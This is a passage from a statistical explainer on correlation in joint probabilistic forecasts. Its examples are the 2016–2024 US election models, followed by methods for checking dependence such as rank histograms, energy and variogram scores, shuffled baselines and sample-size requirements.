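In a tied race, correlation between states has little effect on either candidate's chance of winning, but it greatly changes which combinations of state results are likely. In late September 2024, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Harris a 56% chance of winning, and polls in all seven main swing states were within two points. Seven states can split between two candidates in 128 ways. In Silver's *The 128 paths to the White House*, the most common combination came up 15,273 times in 70,000 simulations and the rarest came up twice. The New York Sun's *Vice President Harris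 Poised for Swing State Sweep* identifies the most common combination as a Harris win in all seven states. A Trump win in all seven was second, coming up 13,912 times.

One candidate or the other swept the swing states in about 42% of the simulations. If the seven states had been independent coin tosses, a sweep would have happened in 1.6%. Silver's final forecast was even closer to a tie. Harris won just over half of 80,000 simulations, according to Salon's *Nate Silver's final forecast* (2024).

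### Two overconfident forecasts in 2016

On the day of the 2016 election, which Trump won, Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium put Clinton's chance of winning at over 99%, while Silver's site FiveThirtyEight put it in the low 70s (Quanta Magazine, 2016).

The next day, Wang (2016), in *Looking ahead*, wrote that the polls had been far off and that he had underestimated the correlated error by a factor of five. He said this explained the gap between his 99% probability and the lower ones on other sites. His method had reduced the problem to a single parameter, but he wrote that "it's still essential to do a good job with that one parameter".

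A simple example shows how much this parameter can matter. Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points and the only uncertainty is a polling error common to all states. If this error has a standard deviation of 4 points, the candidate has a 69% chance of winning. A forecaster who sets it five times too low, at 0.8 points, gets 99.4%. (These are not Wang's figures.)

The statistician Andrew Gelman made a related mistake while updating a forecast with a colleague, Kremp. Their model included correlations between the states' forecast errors. But when they added estimates based on early-voting tallies, they treated the errors in those estimates as uncorrelated, as Gelman (2016) admits in *Election forecasting updating error*. The polls and the early votes both favored Clinton, and combining them raised her probability of winning to nearly 100%. Gelman adds that the correlations in the original model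 may also have been too low.

As with the total for the planner's ten regions, assuming independence makes the average of ten state estimates with a correlation of 0.5 look more than twice as precise as it is. A forecaster who assumes independence will give the new data far too much weight. This can happen even if the rest of the model handles correlation well, because each new data source has its own errors.

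The forecasts favoured the wrong candidate because of errors in the polls, which one reader considered the real failure. But they gave that candidate a near-certain win because they omitted the correlations between state results.

### Auditing FiveThirtyEight's simulations

In 2020, FiveThirtyEight published 40,000 joint draws of the vote margins in every state, so outsiders could check the forecast's dependence assumptions without seeing its secret code. In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, Gelman (2020) selected the draws in which Trump won one state and counted how often he also won another.

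| First state | Second state | Correlation of vote shares | Trump's chance in second state if he wins the first | If he loses the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | 0.81 | 61% | 6% |
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 0.43 | 39% | 13% |
| New Jersey | Alaska | 0.03 | 58% | 80% |
| Washington | Mississippi | −0.42 | 31% | 90% |

The result for Wisconsin and Pennsylvania seems reasonable, but the others are strange. New Jersey is a safe Democratic state, and Alaska and Mississippi usually vote Republican. If Trump won New Jersey, it would probably be because of a large national swing or polling error in his favour, and either should make him more likely to win Alaska too. Trump won New Jersey in about 1% of the draws, or roughly 400, so the 58% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is too small for simulation noise to explain the result.

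The drop in Alaska appears only in the draws with an extreme result in New Jersey. Over all the draws, the correlation between the two states was close to zero, so the correlation alone would not have revealed the problem. The Pennsylvania figure also looks wrong in the tails. To win New Jersey, Trump had to do about 10 points better than forecast. With a correlation of 0.43 and a similar spread in both states, that would raise his expected share in Pennsylvania from 47% to about 51%. He should then have been the favourite there, but his chance was only 39%.

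Gelman first suspected that FiveThirtyEight had added independent, long-tailed errors to each state. After seeing the draws, he concluded that this was part of the explanation, but that many correlations were also too low. Low correlations could explain why the forecasts for individual states were so wide. If state errors largely cancel in the national average, a forecaster has to make each state's spread too large to get a realistic national spread.

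The formula for the variance of a total gives the size of this effect. Suppose there are 50 equal states and the forecaster wants the national vote share to have a standard deviation of 3 points. Each state's standard deviation must then be 3.3 points if the correlation between states is 0.8, and 5.4 points if it is 0.3.

Gelman and colleagues had already noticed signs of this in September 2020. FiveThirtyEight's 95% interval for Biden's vote share in Florida, a closely contested state, ran from 42% to 60%. The forecast also gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the election if he won California, although he would almost certainly win California only in a Republican landslide.

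Silver replied that the correlations were based on microdata (data on individuals) and that the critics would have avoided some wrong assumptions if they had read the published methodology. He agreed that extreme cases are worth examining, but considered the criticisms "more debatable than wrong" and his approach "directionally" right.

FiveThirtyEight's methodology suggests where the negative correlations came from. According to a passage that a reader quoted, FiveThirtyEight simulated polling errors linked to state characteristics, including race, religion, education, latitude and longitude. An error linked to longitude that raises Trump's share in the east lowers it in the west, so it moves New Jersey and Alaska in opposite directions.

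Some readers defended the negative correlations by arguing that a Republican who changed positions enough to win Washington might well lose Mississippi. That would be a good argument a year before an election, but Gelman was writing in late October, when 49 million people had already voted and most of the remaining uncertainty was about polling errors and late national swings. He accepted that some polling errors could be negatively correlated but expected national errors to outweigh them, which seems right for results as extreme as a Trump win in Washington.

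These problems probably had little effect on Biden's forecast chance of winning, but they mattered to readers who wanted to know what a landslide might look like. FlowingData's *Comparing correlation in the FiveThirtyEight and Economist election forecasts* (2020) reports Adam Pearce's finding that the two models' correlations were mostly similar. The main exceptions were two groups of mostly safe states, where FiveThirtyEight's correlations fell below zero.

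### How the Economist model set its correlations

Gelman also worked on the Economist magazine's forecast for 2020. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, describe a model in which support in all the states follows a joint random walk:

μₜ | μₜ₋₁ ~ Normal(μₜ₋₁, Σ)

Here μₜ is the list of support levels on day t, on a transformed scale, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the daily changes. They built the correlations in Σ as follows:

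1. Calculate the correlations between states in past election results and in other predictors, such as education.
2. Set any negative correlations to zero.
3. Add a constant to every entry of the matrix, to make all the states move together more.
4. Adjust the details until the national and state swings look reasonable.

They used a scaled version of the same matrix for the errors in state polls.

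Adding a constant c to every entry of a covariance matrix is equivalent to adding one national shock with variance c to all the states. For example, if every state has variance 1, adding 1 to every entry and rescaling the variances back to 1 raises a correlation of 0 to 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. Similar states remain more strongly correlated than dissimilar ones, but no pair is independent.

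This method relies heavily on judgement. A few weeks after its release, the first version gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. Gelman and colleagues thought this was too high, found some bugs and increased the correlations between states, but the probability fell only to 98%.

The finished Economist model had the opposite weakness to FiveThirtyEight's. *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* (Gelman, 2020) gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for the national vote. For a state's position relative to the nation, it gives about 1.2 points if the state has many polls and 2.1 if it has few. The combined standard deviations are 1.9 and 2.6 points, so the state intervals were all fairly similar in width, which Gelman found suspicious. If the states' relative positions were independent, the shared national error would give two heavily polled states a correlation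 of 0.61 and two rarely polled states a correlation of 0.34.

The FiveThirtyEight and Economist models disagreed most about states with few polls. FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 6% chance in South Dakota, a strongly Republican state. The Economist gave him less than 1%, because it relied more on national polls and on how the state had voted relative to the rest of the country.

Gelman was also concerned about the tails. In late October, a tie in the popular vote was about three standard deviations below Biden's expected share. The chance of a result at least that bad for Biden is 0.1% under a normal distribution and 2% under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Earlier, when Biden's chance of winning was around 85%, the choice of distribution made little difference.

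For 2024, the team estimated the state correlations more carefully and allowed for larger polling errors. In a comment on *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Gelman, 2024), Gelman explains that even on election day the model includes an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the national polling error. Although a state's polling errors have tended to persist from one election to the next, the model does not carry them over because the team assumed that pollsters try to correct their mistakes.

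### What one election can show

With 50 states, a presidential election might seem to provide 50 tests of a forecast. But if the errors are correlated, the states provide much less information than that. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy, the share of states called correctly:

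Var = σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

N is the number of states, T is the number of elections, σ² is the variance of a single call (scored 1 if correct and 0 if not), and ρ is the correlation between calls in the same election. Adding states reduces only the first term. If ρ = 0.2, 50 states provide as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and no number of states would provide more than 5 independent ones.

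Grimmer and colleagues then treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 simulations as the truth and drew thousands of years of elections from them. They compared a forecaster who knew the true probabilities with the Economist's 2020 forecast. It took 21 elections, or 84 years, to tell the two apart reliably using their state win probabilities, and more than 1,000 elections using the error in predicted electoral votes. In reality it would take longer, because the simulation assumes that politics and polling never change.

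The national polling error is especially hard to estimate because each election provides only one observation of it. With ten elections, its estimated standard deviation has a relative standard error of about 22%, even if all ten are equally relevant. That is accurate enough to rule out Wang's fivefold underestimate, but not to distinguish a standard deviation of 3 points from one of 4.

One election can still be strong evidence against a very confident forecast. Wang's forecast gave Trump less than a 1% chance of winning in 2016 and FiveThirtyEight's gave him nearly 30%, so his win was roughly 30 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast. The winner in 2024 is much weaker evidence. Chernov and colleagues note that their final forecasts were closer to the outcome than market prices, both overall and in each of the ten states, but acknowledge that one election can't settle the question.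 By the same standard, their simulation with independent states did even better, because it gave Trump a 96.8% chance instead of 84.2%.

The pattern of state results is better evidence about dependence than the overall winner is. Trump won all seven swing states in 2024, which could mean that the polling errors were shared, or simply that he had a real lead in each state. The evidence for correlation seems strong when the 20% chance of a Trump sweep in Silver's September simulations is compared with the 0.8% chance for seven independent coin tosses. It is weaker with the probabilities from Chernov and colleagues, who had Trump ahead in all seven states. Their probabilities give a sweep a chance of about 58% in the correlated simulation and 26% under independence, a ratio of only about two to one.

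## Checking whether a joint forecast is right

Suppose the planner has three joint forecasts for the ten regions, all with the same correct marginals. One has the correct correlation of 0.5, one treats the regions as independent, and one is comonotone. Over a long run of evenings, they would score as follows:

| Joint forecast | Average CRPS of a single region | CRPS of the total | Coverage of the 90% interval for the total |
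|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.6 | 41.8 | 90% |
| Independent | 5.6 | 46.5 | 52% |
| Comonotone | 5.6 | 42.9 | 97% |

The average over single regions is the same for all three forecasts because each term contains only one region's forecast and outcome. A planner who looks only at this average can't tell which forecast to use.

The same problem affects training, because the proof in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* also applies to training losses. In the paper's example, two series have forecasts and outcomes with variance 1, and each forecast has a correlation of 0.3 with its own outcome. The expected squared error is 1.40 per series, whatever the covariance between one series' forecast and the other's outcome. But the forecasts put the two series in the right order 69% of the time when that covariance is −0.25, and only 52% of the time when it is 0.25.

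None of the 18 training objectives that the paper found for pretrained models scores all the series at one date together. To see how much this matters, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the next hour's returns on 1,000 US stocks, using three different objectives:

| Training objective | Correlation between forecast and actual returns across stocks | Spread of forecasts relative to actual returns |
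|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.046 | 0.03 |
| Correlation across stocks | 0.124 | 25 |
| Both | 0.126 | 1.8 |

A model trained on both objectives ranked the stocks much better than one trained on squared error alone, but its squared error was more than three times as high. For changes in trading volume, which are easier to predict, adding the correlation term raised the correlation only from 0.530 to 0.538. These were all point forecasts, so the experiments do not test whether a model gets the dependence between future values right.

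### Check the marginals

As with the solar sites, a forecast of the total can be too narrow because the forecasts for the individual regions are too narrow. The planner should therefore check each region's forecast before concluding that the error is in the modeled dependence between regions.

When a forecast is a list of draws, the rank of the outcome replaces the PIT. The rank is one plus the number of draws below the outcome, so with 19 draws it runs from 1 to 20. If the forecasts are right, every rank is equally likely, and a histogram of the ranks over many dates is roughly flat. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are consistently too high or too low.

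A flat histogram can hide errors that cancel. If the forecasts are too wide in winter and too narrow in summer, the hump-shaped winter histogram and the U-shaped summer one can combine into a nearly flat one. Separate histograms for different seasons and times of day help reveal such errors.

### Score the statistic that matters

The planner can then compute the total within each joint draw and check the totals as a forecast of one number, using coverage, CRPS and a histogram. The table shows what the histograms would look like for the ten regions, where the true correlation is 0.5. A correct forecast would have 10% of outcomes in each tenth.

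| Statistic and forecast | Outcomes in the lowest tenth | Outcomes in the highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, independent | 29% | 29% | U |
| Total, comonotone | 4% | 4% | Hump |
| Difference between two regions, independent | 3.5% | 3.5% | Hump |
| Maximum, independent | 38% | 7% | Slopes down |

A joint forecast with too little dependence gives a U-shaped histogram for the total and a hump-shaped one for the difference. If the marginals were too narrow instead, both histograms would be U-shaped. The histogram for the maximum slopes down because forecasts that treat the series as independent predict too high a maximum, as in the German wind power study.

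Coverage reveals the error in the total more clearly than the CRPS, which is only 11% higher under independence.

A total makes little sense if the series have different units. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, instead rank each series separately, average the ranks and then rank the outcome's average among those of the draws. To see why this works, take the extreme case where the outcome has the same value in all five series but the 19 draws are independent across series. A draw's high and low ranks mostly cancel in its average, but the outcome's ranks are similar in every series, so its average varies more. The variance of the average rank is about 30.7 for the outcome and 6.7 for a draw. The outcome therefore often comes first or last, which gives the rank histogram a U shape.

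They also simulated forecasts for five successive dates in which every marginal was correct. The histogram was U-shaped when the forecast correlations faded too quickly over time and hump-shaped when they faded too slowly.

*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) notes that almost any summary of a draw can go into such a histogram, and recommends several simple ones, each aimed at a different kind of error. For dependence along a sequence, it uses the average squared difference between neighbouring values, divided by the variance of all the values in the draw. The division makes the summary less sensitive to errors in the spread. In simulations with ten variables, this summary distinguished correlations that were too weak from those too strong.

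Some summaries are much less useful, such as an older method that counts how many draws are at or below a given draw in every series at once. With 15 series, hardly any draw is below another in all of them, so most counts are tied and the ranks are largely random. In the 2013 simulations, the method's rank histogram looked almost flat even when the forecasts had half or twice the correct standard deviation.

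### Apply joint scores

A joint score evaluates all the series together. The energy score extends the CRPS to several series, so it helps to start with the CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. The second term subtracts half the average distance between draws, because a forecast with the right amount of uncertainty should not score worse than one that is too narrow.

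The *energy score* has the same form, but X and y are now lists with a value for every series, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

The *variogram score* compares the differences between series in the forecast with those in the outcome:

VS = Σ wᵢⱼ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of series, the weights wᵢⱼ are often all 1, and p is often 0.5.

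Suppose the forecast for each of two regions consists of four draws, two at 90 megawatts and two at 110, and demand turns out to be 110 in both. The draws can be combined in three ways:

| Joint draws | CRPS of each region | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 90) twice, (110, 110) twice | 5 | 7.07 | 0 |
| (90, 90), (90, 110), (110, 90), (110, 110) | 5 | 8.54 | 5 |
| (90, 110) twice, (110, 90) twice | 5 | 12.93 | 20 |

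For the independent draws in the middle row, the distances to the outcome are 28.3, 20, 20 and 0, with an average of 17.07. The average distance between draws, counting each draw's zero distance to itself, is also 17.07. The energy score is the first average minus half the second, which is 8.54. For the variogram score, two of the four draws have a gap of 20 between the regions and the other two have no gap, so the average square root of the gap is √20/2, or about 2.24. The actual gap is 0, so the score is (√20/2)² = 5.

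If demand had been 110 in one region and 90 in the other, the top and bottom rows would have swapped scores, so a single date shows very little about dependence.

Suppose the regions are both high or both low on three quarters of evenings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The correct joint forecast then has an average energy score of 8.17, only 4% lower than the independent forecast's 8.54. Its average variogram score is 25% lower (3.75 instead of 5).

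In this example, the variogram score and the energy score are equally good at detecting the error. Both depend only on whether the two regions match, so the improvement in each is the same size relative to its variation from evening to evening. Either score would need about 74 evenings to detect the error 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Similarly, in Choi and colleagues' tests with fixed marginals, the improvement in the energy score was tiny, but with ten trajectories the 95% interval for the change in the raw score still excluded zero.

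The variogram score and the energy score miss different errors. If a forecast is 10 megawatts too high in every region, the differences between regions are unaffected, so the variogram score does not change. The energy score detects this error, but it is less sensitive to errors in dependence than to errors in the mean, and it becomes less sensitive as the number of series grows. Series with different units or scales need standardising first, or the largest will dominate the joint scores.

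### Choosing among scores

Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, give two rules for building a score around a particular purpose. A score is *proper* if no forecast can do better on average than the true distribution. They prove that:

- if a forecaster applies the same transformation to the forecast and the outcome, such as taking the total or the maximum, and then uses a proper score, the result is still proper;
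- a weighted sum of proper scores is proper, as long as no weight is negative.

The planner can therefore use the CRPS of the total, or add it to the CRPS of the maximum, without giving anyone a reason to submit a dishonest forecast. But the CRPS of the total is the same for all joint forecasts that imply the same distribution for the total. If the planner also needs to forecast differences between regions, they need another score for those differences.

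Pic and colleagues tested several scores on simulated maps of 400 locations, using 500 outcomes and four wrong forecasts with correct marginals. In two of the wrong forecasts, correlation faded with distance too quickly or too slowly, and in the other two the maps were too rough or too smooth. The variogram score significantly separated the correct forecast from all four, and worked best with a small p such as 0.5. The energy score over the whole map did not detect either error in smoothness.

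Averaging the energy score over small squares detected all four errors. A score based only on adjacent locations was even more sensitive, because distant pairs add mostly noise, but it would miss an error that affects only distant locations. These results suggest that the planner should give more weight to pairs of regions that are likely to be related, such as neighbours.

No score ranks imperfect forecasts in an order that suits every purpose. In another of their simulations, which looked only at marginals, four wrong forecasts had about the same CRPS, but one with the wrong mean was best for the 95% quantile and one with the wrong shape was best for the 75% quantile. I would therefore start by scoring the forecast of the statistic that the decision depends on and, if that score is poor, use the joint scores to find out why.

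### Compare with independent and shuffled draws

A low score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The planner can make two comparison forecasts by recombining the same draws for each region, so that only the dependence between regions changes. One shuffles each region's draws separately, and the other assigns the estimated correlations to the wrong pairs of regions.

A joint forecast that scores better than independent sampling shows only that some dependence is better than none. Comparing it with a version whose correlations have been shuffled tests whether it has the right correlation for each pair. In Choi and colleagues' tests, this shuffling did not clearly change the CRPS of the overall mean and maximum. A planner who needs differences between particular regions should therefore make the comparison with the variogram score or, better, with the CRPS of those differences.

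In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) tested how well scores detect deliberately broken correlations. They fitted a joint model to solar power data, treated it as the truth and introduced three errors. They also calculated how much profit an operator who chooses which plants to run and how much electricity to promise would lose from each error. The table shows how often each score detected the error with 30 dates, 100 draws and 9,864 future values.

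| Error | Loss of profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the CRPS did no better than chance at detecting the missing correlations, nor did the variogram score at detecting the added constant, which was the most expensive error. An operator who used only one of these scores could miss a costly error.

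### Look at conditional predictions

A joint forecast can have good average scores and still give implausible results in unusual situations, as with New Jersey and Alaska in FiveThirtyEight's election forecast. To look for such problems, the planner can select the draws in which one region's value is extreme and check whether the values for the other regions are plausible.

Region 1 exceeds its 95th percentile in about 200 of 4,000 draws. If the correlation is 0.5 and the forecast is jointly normal, region 2 should average about 110 megawatts in those draws, with a standard error of 0.6. If it averages 100, the draws probably contain no dependence. If it averages 90, the planner should look for a reason high demand in one region would mean low demand in the other, and suspect a mistake if there isn't one.

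Past data can help, but extreme evenings are rare. In a record of 300 evenings, region 1 exceeds its 95th percentile on only about 15, so region 2's average on those evenings has a standard error of about 2.3 megawatts. That is precise enough to distinguish an average of 110 megawatts from 100, but not from 107. The planner therefore has to rely partly on knowledge of how the regions work. Marcotte and colleagues also recommend plotting the forecast correlations, which can reveal an odd one between two series before anyone calculates a score.

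### The US variant nowcast hub

Some public forecasting projects now collect joint draws. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, the US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub. A *nowcast* estimates the current situation from incomplete data. Laboratories often take weeks to report genetic sequences, so teams estimate what share of infections each variant causes.

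Each week, teams can submit estimates of the shares of up to ten variant categories in the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, for each of the 42 days from 31 days ago to 10 days ahead. Teams may submit only averages, but a probabilistic submission must consist of 100 joint draws. In every draw, the shares in each state on each day must add up to 1. Teams can include dependence between states and days in the draws but don't have to.

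Nobody observes the true shares, so the hub scores predicted counts of sequences instead. It works as follows:

1. Wait 90 days, until laboratories have reported nearly all the sequences.
2. Take the number of sequences for a state and day, and one of the team's 100 draws.
3. Simulate 100 sets of variant counts from the shares in that draw.
4. Repeat for the other draws, which gives 10,000 simulated sets of counts.
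5. Compare these with the actual counts using the energy score.

The main analysis left out days for which some sequences were already available when teams submitted, so that teams would not benefit from copying the early data.

MacArthur and colleagues evaluated submissions from October 2024 to June 2025. Two teams submitted joint draws, and the hub added a baseline that pooled the national data and gave every state the same forecast. Energy scores are relative to the baseline, which scores 1, and lower is better. The University of Massachusetts model scored 0.99 outside California and 1.01 in California. The University of Georgia model scored 1.26 in California. The baseline probably did well because many states had too little data for a separate estimate. Idaho, Maine and Nebraska each had one sequence in the period, compared with 9,220 in California.

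These results give little information about dependence between states or days, because the hub calculates the energy score separately for each state and day. A team could shuffle its draws separately in every state without changing its expected score. The score does reflect how the variants' shares vary together within a state, but they must do so to some extent because they add up to 1. To test dependence between states, the hub could score a statistic such as the number of states in which a new variant makes up most of the sequences.

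### How many dates and draws are enough

The number of past dates needed to detect an error in the forecast depends on the size of the error. For the ten regions, 20 independent evenings are enough to detect that a forecast of the total wrongly treats the regions as independent. If the planner rejects a forecast when at least five of the 20 outcomes fall outside its 90% interval, a correct forecast is rejected 4% of the time and one that assumes independence is rejected 99% of the time. But distinguishing a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.5 would take about 390 evenings, because the two correlations give standard deviations of the total that differ by only 9%.

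To compare how well scores detect small errors, Marcotte and colleagues made each error just large enough for the log score, which uses the full probability density, to detect it 80% of the time with 30 dates. Many models that generate draws do not provide this density, so forecasters often have to use other scores. The table shows how often these scores detected the same errors, averaged over problems of different sizes and using the best number of draws for each.

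| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 77% | 83% | 10% |
| All standard deviations too low | 45% | 61% | 78% |
| Equal correlations between all series missing | 8% | 25% | 24% |
| Correlations within separate pairs missing | 8% | 11% | 21% |

In most tests with 30 dates, the energy and variogram scores did not detect that correlations were missing. They would have needed hundreds or thousands of dates to match the log score. Finding no error in dependence with 30 dates is therefore weak evidence that the dependence is right, unless any error would have been large.

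More draws also help, but only up to a point, because they reduce noise in the forecast but not in the outcomes. When there were fewer draws than variables, the CRPS and energy score detected an error in the mean less than 20% of the time, and would have needed about 300 dates to match the log score. Statistics that depend on extremes need more draws than averages do. In Choi and colleagues' tests, adding both kinds of dependence improved the CRPS of the overall maximum by 17% with 10 trajectories, 25% with 50 and 26% with 100, while the improvement in the variogram score across series stayed between 4.2% and 4.7%.

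With few draws, the choice of formula also affects the score. An average of the distances over all pairs of draws includes each draw's zero distance to itself, which makes the forecast look narrower than it is. Choi and colleagues avoid this in the energy score by averaging only over pairs of different draws. In the two-region example, doing the same for the CRPS lowers it from 5 to 3.3. The planner should use the same formula and number of draws for every forecast in a comparison.

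A planner who checks the histogram after every new evening will eventually reject a correct forecast by chance if each check is an ordinary significance test. Allen and colleagues recommend a method that allows continuous checking. For each new outcome, the forecaster multiplies a running total by

(M + 1) × p(R)

where M is the number of draws, R is the outcome's rank and p(R) is the probability of that rank as estimated from earlier outcomes. With 19 draws, a rank that earlier outcomes suggest has a 15% chance multiplies the total by 3. The forecaster can reject the forecast at the 5% level as soon as the total reaches 20. For the ten regions, with the ranks grouped into tenths, the total would typically grow by a factor of 1.44 per evening under the independent forecast. It would reach 20 after eight or nine evenings if the planner knew the true frequencies in advance, and later if the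 planner had to learn them.

All these numbers assume that errors are independent from one date to the next, which is not the case when the forecast periods overlap.

Marcotte and colleagues found that papers on joint forecasting typically tested models on only 5 to 57 forecast dates, with 100 to 1,000 draws and hundreds or thousands of future values. A common electricity data set has 5,790 time points, but the papers usually used only seven forecast dates from it.
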